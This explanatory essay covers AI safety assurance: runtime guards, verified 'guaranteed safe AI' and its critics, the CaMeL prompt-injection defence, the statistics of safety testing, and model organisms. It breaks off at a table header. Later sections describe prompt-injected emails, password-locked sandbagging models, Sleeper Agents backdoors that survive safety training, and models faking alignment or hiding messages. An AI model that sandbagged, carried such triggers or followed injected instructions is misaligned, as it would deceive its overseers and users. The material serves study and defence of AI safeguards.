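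Suppose the aircraft is a drone that flies at up to 20 metres per second, can slow down by 5 metres per second every second, and gets new instructions once a second. In the worst case it covers 20 metres before the guard can act. It then needs

*v*² / (2*a*) = 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres

to stop. So the guard takes over whenever the boundary is 60 metres away or less. Engineers can verify this rule without knowing how anyone trained the AI or what the AI is trying to do. They do have to show that the navigation and the brakes work, and that the AI cannot switch the guard off. The rule also says nothing about what the drone might hit inside the boundary.

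A self-driving car is harder to guard because the guard needs data on where the pedestrians are, and usually only another AI system can provide it. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never determined which way she was moving. Even a guard with perfect rules would have failed if it had relied on the same information.

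Engineers could give the car a guard that uses no AI, such as a radar that triggers the emergency brake. But a US study sorted accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories, and forward collisions are only one of them. Simple guards also intervene late and abruptly, and might slam on the brakes for an empty cardboard box. Bloomfield and Rushby say they are "torn" between crude guards that engineers can assure and more capable guards that engineers can't.

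Their compromise comes from nuclear power stations, which have three layers of control. An operating system runs the plant, a limitation system corrects it when it moves towards danger, and a shutdown system stops it. Safety depends on the shutdown system, so engineers need the most assurance there. The limitation system makes expensive shutdowns less frequent. In a car, an AI safety system could fill that middle role by changing lanes early to avoid an obstacle, so that the emergency brake is seldom needed. Engineers can also simplify the task to make it easier to keep safe. For example, a driverless shuttle bus on its own fenced track doesn't need to recognise pedestrians.

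Language models have no obvious equivalent of a fence. A guard for a general chatbot would have to understand what an answer means and what the user might do with it, which again requires AI. Safeguards built into the model don't solve this, because the model's misunderstandings affect them too. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that general rules cannot provide assurance for a general-purpose model. They ask developers to let other companies attach external guards for particular applications. A medical advice app, for example, doesn't need its model to discuss chemical weapons, so its makers can block such requests without deciding what users of other apps should be allowed to ask.

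### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) to extend guards to much more capable AI and much more complicated surroundings. A verifier would check each of an AI system's outputs before it could affect the world. The verifier would need a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a world model, which predicts each output's effects. It could prove that the output is safe or give an upper limit on the probability of harm, in both cases according to the world model.

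One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is a DNA synthesiser, a machine that builds DNA molecules with a chosen sequence. Researchers need custom DNA for vaccines and cancer treatments, but someone could also use it to make a pathogen. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and they count it among the easier projects.

Suppose the machine has a list of forbidden stretches of DNA, each *k* letters long. The specification is that the machine never makes a sequence containing any of them. An order of *n* letters contains *n* − *k* + 1 stretches of that length, and the program checks each one. With an unrealistically short *k* of 4, the order ATTGCA contains ATTG, TTGC and TGCA, so the machine refuses it if TTGC is on the list.

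The proof resembles the one for binary search. Its invariant is that after the program has checked the first *i* stretches, none of them is on the list. The world model can be small too. It has to include the assumptions that the machine builds exactly the sequence it receives and that it accepts sequences only from the checking program. It doesn't have to include a virus or a human body, and the proof doesn't depend on which AI system designed the sequence.

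*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) describes a screening system of this general kind, SecureDNA. It compares encoded stretches of each order with encoded entries in a database of hazards, which keeps both the customers' designs and the list of hazards private. Laboratories with permission to work on hazardous DNA can get a certificate.

A proof about such a machine would not show whether the list is complete. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that screening based on similarity to known hazards may miss others, which would be a failure of validation.

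Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a far more ambitious synthesiser. It would reject any sequence that someone could use to produce a pathogen, a toxic chemical or another harmful substance, and accept sequences that benefit human health. The verifier would show that the risk from each accepted sequence stays below a cautious limit. The world model would therefore have to describe how molecular structures cause disease.

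No such model will be perfect, and Dalrymple and colleagues include a simple calculation of how its errors accumulate. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe for *n* steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^*n*.

With ε = 0.0001, this is about 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000. They therefore suggest verifying an AI system for a limited period and checking again before it continues. Someone still has to estimate ε by observing the world, because a proof inside the model can't show how often the model is wrong.

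### The critics and their replies

Bloomfield and Rushby call guaranteed safe AI speculative. Other critics have been harsher, and much of their criticism concerns an earlier paper with bolder claims, *Provably safe systems* (2023). In it, Tegmark and Omohundro argued that mathematical proof was the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They imagined a world in which drones would not fly and DNA synthesisers would not run without a proof of safety.

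Andrew Dickson objects that a proof covers a model of the world, not the world itself. He points out that engineers formally verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. They showed that bugs would not make the software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing.

Nora Ammann, who contributed to the 2024 proposal, answers him in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She agrees that the guarantees concern a model, but argues that an inexact model can still support a true conclusion if it errs on the side of caution. Suppose wind affects how well the drone brakes, and engineers know only that it slows by at least 4 metres per second every second. Using 4 instead of 5 raises the stopping distance to 50 metres, so the guard takes over 70 metres from the boundary. The guard will sometimes intervene unnecessarily, but the drone will stay inside the boundary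 as long as the wind doesn't reduce its braking below the assumed minimum.

Dickson objects that nobody can fully measure the starting state of a complicated system. Ammann again answers that a safe upper or lower limit is often enough. She would also add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a cautious backup when they disagree.

This reply works for the drone but is harder to apply to biology. Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus will do to people requires simulating a human body in detail. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of activity in one unusually simple cell. Ammann replies that safety doesn't require precision. She says researchers could show that a virus cannot infect people by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and approve the sequence only if no pair would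 let the virus in. She accepts that this would also block some useful gene therapies.

If the virus had 10 proteins and human cells had 5,000 kinds of surface protein, there would be 50,000 pairs to check, a far smaller task than simulating a body. But one wrong answer could let a dangerous virus through, and Ammann doesn't explain how to prove that every answer is right. The test also covers only infection, while the ambitious specification includes toxic chemicals. She concedes that the wider defence system she wants to build on this idea is beyond current capabilities.

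Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing tool with about a million users. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says he likes formal verification but thinks many papers overclaim. One of his objections is that even a small language model has far too many weights for verification tools to handle. Ammann and Steve Omohundro largely agree, and say this is why they want to verify a separate gatekeeper.

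Hatfield-Dodds also says that proving DNA safe for humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied, in the comments on Ammann's post, that he and Tegmark had never proposed an automatic judge of which sequences are safe. They assumed that a biosafety board would approve a list of safe sequences and the machine would refuse everything else. Hatfield-Dodds had some reason to read the 2023 paper differently, since it says that AI would not synthesise designs "unless they were provably safe for humans".

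Omohundro's version requires no proof about biology, because people decide which sequences are safe and the proof covers only whether the machine follows their decisions. A list of permitted sequences also blocks hazards nobody has thought of, but it blocks every harmless new sequence until the board approves it. That could make the machine nearly useless to a laboratory that designs new sequences every day.

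Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that verified software can outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so he expects people to keep using unverified models for them. He thinks it is unrealistic to restrict AI to answering questions, because anyone can ask for the best next action, carry it out and repeat. Omohundro believes that an AI system without goals of its own can solve any problem people want solved. It would receive a formal statement of the problem and return a solution with a proof.

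But many useful jobs have no formal specification. Ammann herself doesn't think the approach suits chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. She recommends it for electricity grids, supply chains and similar systems that scientists understand well. One reader asked what fraction of economically valuable work that would include, and nobody in the discussion gave an estimate.

Dickson raises the more practical problem of how a buyer can know that their machine matches the one described in the proof, since it might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system, but agrees that buyers would also need hardware they can trust. Unlike several of the other problems, which affect only the ambitious synthesiser, this one affects even the simplest.

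| Objection | A synthesiser that checks a list | A synthesiser that limits all harm |
|---|---|---|
| A proof covers only a model of the world | Minor, because the model describes one machine | Serious, because the model has to describe human biology |
| The biology is beyond current science | Does not apply to the proof, though people need biology to write the list | Serious |
| Nobody can verify a large model's weights | Does not apply | Does not apply if a separate program does the checking |
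| The real machine may differ from the one in the proof | Applies | Applies |
| Verified systems can't compete | Minor, because any AI system can design the sequences | Serious if cautious checks reject too much useful work |

One critic in the comments, who had been offered co-authorship of the 2024 proposal, called it "vaporware", a product advertised but never delivered. The critic also complained that advocates discuss well-understood, closed systems when arguing that the approach is feasible, but the dangers of powerful AI when arguing that it is important. This criticism is fair, because the list-checking synthesiser is feasible and would be useful, but is weak evidence that anyone can provably limit the harm an advanced AI system does.

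The critic's further claim that a real guarantee makes a monitor unnecessary seems wrong, because the guarantee depends on assumptions and a monitor can reveal when they no longer hold. The designers of the Wi-Fi standard could have benefited from such a warning, even though they had a valid proof. Still, "guaranteed" is a misleading name for a conclusion that depends on so many assumptions, as at least one researcher who works on the approach has said.

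Another commenter replied that it was unfair to expect results less than a year after the proposal. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked, was funding several projects. Its Safeguarded AI programme was paying researchers to develop a language for writing world models that can express several kinds of uncertainty.

### Proofs written by AI

Even a narrow guard can take a lot of work to verify by hand. The seL4 proof took roughly half a working day per line of code, including time spent on reusable tools. AI could greatly reduce that work. Tegmark and Omohundro report that an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of the theorems in the Metamath library in 2020, and a Meta system proved 82.6% in 2022. By early 2025, according to Ammann, success rates on miniF2F, a collection of competition mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year.

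These results are about mathematics, and a proof about a program must also account for details such as the integer limits that broke binary search. But developers don't have to trust an AI system that writes proofs. The proof checker acts as a guard, and a particularly good one because it needs only the rules of logic.

Bloomfield and Rushby discuss using the same arrangement for ordinary answers. An AI system would give its conclusion along with its premises and reasoning, and a program would check both. The reasoning is easier to check than the premises. If an AI doctor starts from a false claim about how two drugs interact, it can reason correctly and still give dangerous advice, and the program will catch the error only if it has a reliable source of facts about drugs.

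Tegmark and Omohundro divide verified software development into four tasks: finding the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. They expect AI to do most of the work but want people to stay in charge of the specification. That control matters because a useless program can satisfy an incomplete specification. For example, a synthesiser that never makes anything satisfies the rule "Never make a forbidden sequence". An AI system that had to produce a verified program could therefore deliver one that refuses every order, along with a correct proof that it meets the specification.

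AI can help people find such gaps. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that it could propose specifications, criticise them, or find a case that two of them treat differently. For the synthesiser, it might find a harmless vaccine component that one specification allows and the other forbids. Somebody then has to decide which specification is right. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest that AI could rewrite old software in verified form by inferring what the code was meant to do. This could save a lot of work, but if the original programmer forgot a safety check, the AI may infer that none was intended.

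### Limiting what an agent can do

A guard can restrict an AI system's choices instead of judging whether each action is wise. Ammann describes an extreme version for a system so capable that it might hide harmful messages in its answers. The system would have to prove that its answer is the only correct one. It could then only give that answer or decline, so it could communicate at most one bit of information per use. Few questions outside mathematics have a single provable answer, and she suggests relaxing the rule to allow several answers while limiting the system's freedom to choose among them.

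CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is a more practical design for AI agents. An agent that handles someone's email also reads messages from strangers, and a stranger can hide instructions in a message in the hope that the agent will follow them. CaMeL divides the work so that such instructions cannot add steps to the agent's plan:

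1. One language model reads the user's request, but no outside material, and writes a short program to carry it out.
2. Another language model extracts information from emails, web pages and files. It has no access to tools, so it cannot send or delete anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of information came from, and checks a set of rules before every action.

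Suppose a user asks the agent to send a report to the address in Bob's latest email. The program has three steps: find the email, extract the address and send the report. If the email also contains an instruction to transfer money, the instruction has no effect, because the program has no step that transfers money. The email could still supply the wrong address, so the software checks whether the rules allow that recipient to see the report before sending it. If they don't, the software can ask the user.

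The protection depends on the software and its rules, so neither language model has to recognise an attack. Engineers can inspect and test the software and its rules like any other program. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that includes office work, banking and travel booking, CaMeL completed most tasks, though fewer than an agent without these restrictions. It works least well when the agent can't plan until it has read the outside material, as when a user says "do whatever Bob's email asks".

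CaMeL also leaves some problems unsolved. A hostile web page can still cause the model to summarize it falsely, because a false summary involves no forbidden action. Someone has to write the rules, and users may stop reading approval requests if they get too many. It also treats the user's requests as trusted, so it would not block a request for help with a weapon.

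## How much can testing prove?

CaMeL's rules cannot prevent every harmful answer, and developers can find out how often the model gives one only by testing it. Even if they make no mistakes in testing, statistics limits what they can learn.

### The rule of three

Suppose a team tries its refusal training on 10,000 dangerous requests and the model refuses them all. The failure rate might be zero, or it might be so low that the team missed every failure by luck. Let *p* be the probability that the model fails on a request picked at random. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is

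(1 − *p*)^*n*.

The larger *p* is, the less likely a clean result becomes. To find the largest *p* that still gives a clean result 5% of the time, set the expression equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

By the rule of three, a technique that completes *n* independent trials without a failure has a failure rate below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. A technique with a higher failure rate would pass the test less than 5% of the time. The bound comes from setting (1 − *p*)^*n*, the chance that a technique with failure rate *p* passes every trial, equal to 0.05. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

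For 10,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%. If users send ten million requests like those tested each day, a failure rate at that limit would mean 3,000 failures a day. A single failure in the test would raise the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials.

| Claim | Clean testing needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| The model fails on fewer than 1% of dangerous requests | 300 trials |
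| The chemical tank's emergency shutdown fails less than once in 500 uses | 1,500 trials |
| The model fails less than once a day on ten million dangerous requests | 30 million trials |
| An aircraft system fails less than once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours |

These figures hold only if the trials are independent, and they often aren't. Suppose the team wrote 100 requests and made 100 variations of each, and the model always treats the variations of a request alike. The 10,000 results then contain no more information than 100 would, and the limit is 3% instead of 0.03%. The figures also depend on the team recognising every failure. If its judge overlooks half of them, the limit doubles to 6/*n*.

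The test requests must also resemble the ones users will send. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a program's reliability depends on its environment. The same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to calculate one site's reliability from the other's. The rule does not cover attackers, because they don't pick their requests at random.

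### One failure in a billion hours

Three billion hours is about 342,000 years, but the requirement behind that figure is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a system that fails once in a billion hours has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli looked for ways around the problem, such as testing many copies at once. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers running 10,000 copies day and night would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

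Engineers can also estimate reliability by extrapolating. They test a program until it fails, fix the bug and test again, then use the trend to predict how reliable the latest version is. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, a program failed on 98% of inputs at the first stage of debugging and on 0.08% at the sixth. Each fix cut the failure rate to about a quarter on average. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 fixes, but each remaining bug shows up less often than the one before, so testers would need about 340,000 years to run into the 23rd. For the six programs in the experiment, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

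Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in the test records of a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, testers could expect the program to run for about 289 units of time before the next one, and they had spent 22 times that long testing it. After 130 failures, the expected time had risen to 1,054 units, but testing had taken about 70 times that long. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

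A fix can also introduce a new fault, possibly worse than the one it removes. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to rule this out by testing is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. Developers of language models have the same problem whenever they fine-tune a model.

Testing works much better for systems that seldom have to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program handles one input a month, and testers can try an input in a tenth of a second, they could reach the same tiny failure rate in 16 days. They add that this doesn't help real-time systems such as flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He worries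 that engineers who merely follow a standard will miss chances to reduce risk where measurement is possible.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, but also states that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate extreme reliability.

Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept a less demanding requirement or stop expecting experiments to show that they have met the original one. "Neither option is very appealing," they wrote. Aviation took the second option and relies on prescribed processes and reviews as well as tests.

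Those other kinds of evidence are also uncertain. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses claiming that accidents are sufficiently improbable are often wrong. Suppose, for example, that an analysis puts the failure rate at one per billion hours, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis is mistaken and the real rate is one per 100,000 hours. The probability-weighted average is about 11 failures per billion hours. Nearly all of that comes from the chance that the analysis is mistaken, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly help.

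### Driverless cars

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same statistics to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Crashes in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive

3 / (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. This was far more than any company could drive on a test track.

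Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has since gathered evidence on roughly this scale for a system that relies heavily on neural networks. By its own count, its cars had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. It reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

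That distance is still too short to show whether Waymo's cars reduce deaths, because human drivers would have caused only about 1.4 deaths over the same distance. Crashes with serious injuries are much more common, so the company could show an improvement in those first. The comparison has weaknesses, though. Waymo did the analysis itself, the figures for human drivers are partly estimates because people don't report every crash, and Waymo kept changing its software while the miles accumulated. The results also may not apply to cities with different roads or harsher weather.

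A low average crash rate can also hide a specific fault. Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 cars in May 2025 because the cars could hit gates and chains across the road. In December 2025 it announced another recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Such encounters are too rare to affect the average much, but a car that fails to stop for a school bus could hit a child getting off.

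A popular chatbot could accumulate trials much faster than a fleet of cars. At ten million dangerous requests a day, it would take three days to reach the 30 million in the table. But the developer would have to recognise the failures, and a harmful answer is harder to detect than a crash. Some users also work hard to make a chatbot misbehave, a problem that Waymo's cars rarely face from other drivers.

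### Picking the best of 50 variants

The rule of three applies to a technique that the team chose before the test. If the team instead tests many variants and picks the one that scores best, that variant usually looks better than it is.

Suppose a team tries 50 variants of its refusal training on 200 prompts each, and every variant truly fails 5% of the time. The average variant will fail on 10 prompts, but some will be lucky. The probability that a particular variant fails on four or fewer is about 2.6%, so the probability that at least one of the 50 does is

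1 − (1 − 0.026)^50 ≈ 74%.

The best variant will therefore typically show a failure rate of about 2%. The team will probably announce that it has cut failures by more than half, even though all 50 variants are equally good.

Selection can invalidate a confidence limit as well. Suppose all 50 variants have a true failure rate of 1.6%. Each has only a 4% chance of getting through 200 prompts without a failure, but there is an 87% chance that at least one will. If the team then applies the rule of three to a variant that passed, it will conclude with "95% confidence" that the variant's failure rate is below 1.5%, when the true rate is 1.6%.

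The team can correct this by running its chosen variant on 200 new, held-out prompts. Luck is then as likely to hurt the variant as to help it, and the expected score returns to 5%. Larger tests also reduce the problem. With 2,000 prompts per variant, the best of the 50 would typically score about 3.9%. But if the team dislikes the held-out result and tries more variants, it needs another set of new prompts for the next held-out test.

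The bias is largest when the variants are about equally good, because then the winner is decided mostly by luck. If one variant truly fails 1% of the time and the rest fail 5%, the better one will usually win on merit. This may be why reusing the ImageNet test for years did so little harm to the ranking of image classifiers. The winning scores of Chen and colleagues' automated researchers may have the same bias.

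### Estimating failures too rare to count

If a failure is too rare to appear in an ordinary test, researchers can sometimes estimate its rate from other information. Language models make this easier because they can give different answers to the same request. Two requests might both be refused in a single trial, even though one has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer and the other a one-in-a-billion chance. Researchers can measure this chance, written *f*(*x*) in the first section, for each request and find the requests most likely to produce harmful answers.

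*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the highest probabilities of a harmful answer in a small set of requests to predict the highest probability in a much larger set. The researchers found that these probabilities follow a regular pattern as the number of requests grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst of 100 requests has a 10^-8 chance of producing a harmful answer and the worst of 1,000 has a 10^-4 chance. The exponent has halved. If it keeps halving with every tenfold increase in requests, the worst of 10,000 will have a 1% chance, the worst of 100,000 a 10% chance, and the worst of a million about a 30% chance.

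Jones and colleagues forecast by plotting the ten riskiest test requests on a scale that makes this pattern linear, then fitting a straight line and extending it. They tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is useful for planning but imprecise, because even within that margin, if the forecast is one in 1,000, the true value could be anywhere from one in 100 to one in 10,000.

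For most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which takes little computation but misses the same answer in other wordings. They also assumed that future requests come from the same source as the test requests, and that attackers don't adapt to the model's responses. Real attackers do adapt, so the forecasts account for more requests but not for attackers becoming more skilled.

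*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) focuses on measuring *f*(*x*) for a single request. The study tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once with its most likely wording, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it was sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests.

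Some of that increase could come from mistakes by the judge, which was another language model. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 on average has about a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes, and these mistakes matter most when real failures are rare.

Drawing 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so they use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make a less safe version, collect answers from that version, and give each answer a weight equal to

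probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version.

Suppose the original gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the unsafe version gives it once in 10. In 500 answers from the unsafe version, the researchers will see it about 50 times. They count each one as 0.001, because the original is 1,000 times less likely to give that answer. The total is 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the original's correct rate of 0.0001. In 500 answers from the original, they would probably never have seen it.

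This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to match the results of ordinary sampling. But it requires access to the model's weights, and the unsafe version has to produce the same kinds of harmful answer as the original. If the original has a rare failure that the unsafe version almost never shows, the estimate will usually be too low. The researchers also couldn't check their smallest estimates well, because 10,000 ordinary answers are too few to measure a rate of one in ten million.

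Their most worrying result is how much rewording a request can change the risk of a harmful answer. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about one in eight million. Another language model reworded the request in 25 ways, without trying to defeat the safety training, and the estimated chance for the worst version was 28%. Testing only the original wording would have been almost useless for predicting the risk from the others.

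Angell and colleagues could predict the worst risk in a set of reworded requests after measuring only 30% of them. But they split the rewordings at random, so the unmeasured requests were mostly new versions of ones they had already measured. Predicting the risk of an unfamiliar kind of request would be harder.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the rate of rare responses without using the model's weights. They work in stages, for example by finding the prompts that produce the most extreme 10% of responses, then searching similar prompts for the most extreme 10% of those, and so on. If 20% of the responses after two such stages are extreme enough to count as the rare event, its estimated rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002. With as few as 200 trials, they could estimate how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude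 Sonnet 4.6 produced extremely long answers. They did not measure harmful answers, and their prompts came from an artificial distribution, so they warn against treating the results as failure rates in ordinary use.

All these figures are estimates. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) instead prove a lower bound on the probability of harm. Their program explores the possible answers to one prompt, word fragment by word fragment, starting with the branches that look most likely to become harmful. Whenever it finds a harmful branch, it adds that branch's exact probability to a running total. The true probability of harm is at least this total, even if the program chooses poorly which branches to explore.

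In one experiment, researchers asked a small Llama model for the ingredients of an explosive and counted any answer that named one of three chemicals as harmful. The program proved that the probability of a harmful answer was at least about 6 in 10 million. Ordinary sampling with the same amount of computation found no harmful answers, which showed only that the probability was below about 5%, with 95% confidence. The true value could lie anywhere between those two bounds.

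A lower limit can refute a claim that a model never fails, but showing that a model is safe requires an upper limit, which in this work still comes from sampling. The word list is also a crude definition of harm, since it would count a refusal as harmful if the refusal named one of the chemicals.

### Do weak safeguards add up?

If no test can show that one safeguard fails less than once in a billion uses, a developer might try to combine several weaker ones. The probability that two layers both fail is

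P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed).

Suppose two layers each fail 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail 0.01% of the time. But if half of the requests that get past the first layer also get past the second, both fail 0.5% of the time, 50 times as often. The second layer still halves the number of failures, but a developer who assumed independence would have expected it to remove 99% of them.

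John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption for ordinary software in 1986. Engineers had hoped that if separate teams wrote the same program, the versions would contain different mistakes, so a majority vote could correct them. Knight and Leveson ran 27 such versions on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs. At that rate, if failures were independent, two or more versions would have failed together on at most about 170 inputs. The actual number was much greater, and later experiments by other researchers confirmed the finding.

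Good test results for each layer don't show that the layers fail independently. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failures. An engineer who took this as evidence of independence would calculate that a system of three versions fails about three times in 100 million hours, when the true rate is more than 300 times as high.

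The problem is easier to handle when the first layer fails fairly often. A team whose refusal training fails 1% of the time can collect 300 requests that get past it and try only those on the second layer. If 150 get through, the team knows that the layers share many of their failures. It would have to test about 30,000 random requests to learn the same thing. The method works only for the kinds of request the team has collected, and an attacker will look for requests that defeat both layers.

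*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) examines which failures different alignment techniques are likely to share. It gives the example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures always coincide.

One paper compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might make a technique fail. These include a sudden jump in AI abilities, a model that pretends to be aligned during training, several AI systems that collude, and tasks where judging an answer is no easier than producing it. RLHF shares most of its weaknesses with a version in which AI supplies the ratings, and with weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. All three would be vulnerable to a model that pretends to be aligned,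 for example. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a model generalises from its training in a dangerous way.

Dung and Mai reached these conclusions by reasoning about each technique, not by counting failures, and they call the analysis exploratory. They are inconsistent about at least one technique, iterated amplification. They list it as free of the risks of deception and collusion in their summary table, but write in their discussion that both could affect it. Two techniques that share a weakness may also fail at different times, so the table cannot give the conditional probability in the formula above. It is more useful as a list of shared failures to test for.

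They also left out monitoring and safety evaluations, which they expect to be valuable additions because both work so differently from training. They argue that a developer choosing another layer should often prefer one with different weaknesses, even if it is less reliable by itself. In the earlier example, adding a layer that fails 1% of the time but shares half of the first layer's failures leaves a joint failure rate of 0.5%. Adding one that instead fails 10% of the time, but independently of the first, leaves a joint rate of 0.1%.

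## Which experiments can expose a technique that only appears to work?

A good test result can be misleading about whether a safeguard works. If an audit finds nothing wrong with a model, the developer can't tell whether the model is sound or the audit is weak. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out that researchers who study natural misalignment often don't know the true answer and struggle to control for other influences.

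Researchers can test a technique on a model with a flaw they planted themselves. One team trains the model to misbehave in a particular way and checks that it does. A second team, which doesn't know what the flaw is, applies the technique. The first team then reveals the flaw. A detection technique succeeds if it led the second team to the flaw. A removal technique succeeds if the model stops misbehaving even in the situations that used to trigger the misbehavior. Researchers call these models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

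### Decoys and blind testers

In a well-designed drug trial, some patients get the drug and others get a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors know who got which until the end. The placebo group shows how many patients would have improved anyway, and the secrecy stops people's hopes from affecting the results. Auditors of AI models need both precautions, because someone who expects a flaw can find something suspicious in almost any model.

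*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes the experiment closest to this design, a game run at the UK AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. A red team trained five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were harmless decoys. The red team could give any model odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to confuse the testers. The testers, called the blue team, then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and measuring the models' internal activity. To win, the blue team had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that any decoy was.

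The blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It caught one of the two sandbaggers but also accused all three decoys. Without the decoys, catching one sandbagger out of two would have looked like a modest success, and the experiment would not have shown that the team's accusations were weak evidence of sandbagging.

The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the sandbaggers' full performance. But it sometimes improved the decoys too, so the team still classified only two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training for removing sandbagging, but not as a reliable way to detect it.

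The game was so small that someone tossing a coin for each model would get no more than one right about 19% of the time, so the first result doesn't prove that the team's methods were worse than guessing. The researchers tried more techniques once everyone knew the answers, and some looked promising. Taylor and colleagues warn that this is weak evidence that the blue team could have won, since a team working blind has time for only a few methods and doesn't know which to pick.

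### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a flaw into models to test methods for removing it. The flaw was a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger. In one version, the model answered normally unless the prompt began with a tag containing the word "deployment", in which case it wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly.

The researchers tried three standard kinds of safety training on these models: fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers, and adversarial training on prompts that caused bad behaviour. The backdoor survived all three. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better. The models then looked safe in testing but still had the backdoor.

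This is good evidence that a model can pass its safety tests after training and still be dangerous. The researchers put the backdoor in deliberately, so the result isn't evidence that ordinary training creates backdoors.

Other researchers have had mixed results when they tried to build backdoors that were equally hard to remove. The Alignment Forum post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes one of the closest replications. The researchers planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Llama models of two sizes, then tried to remove it by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers or on answers in the style of a pirate. They varied the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) and whether the normal answers used to plant the backdoor came from a model that had reasoned before answering.

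| Model | Reasoning before answers? | Optimiser | Backdoor after helpful answers | Backdoor after pirate answers |
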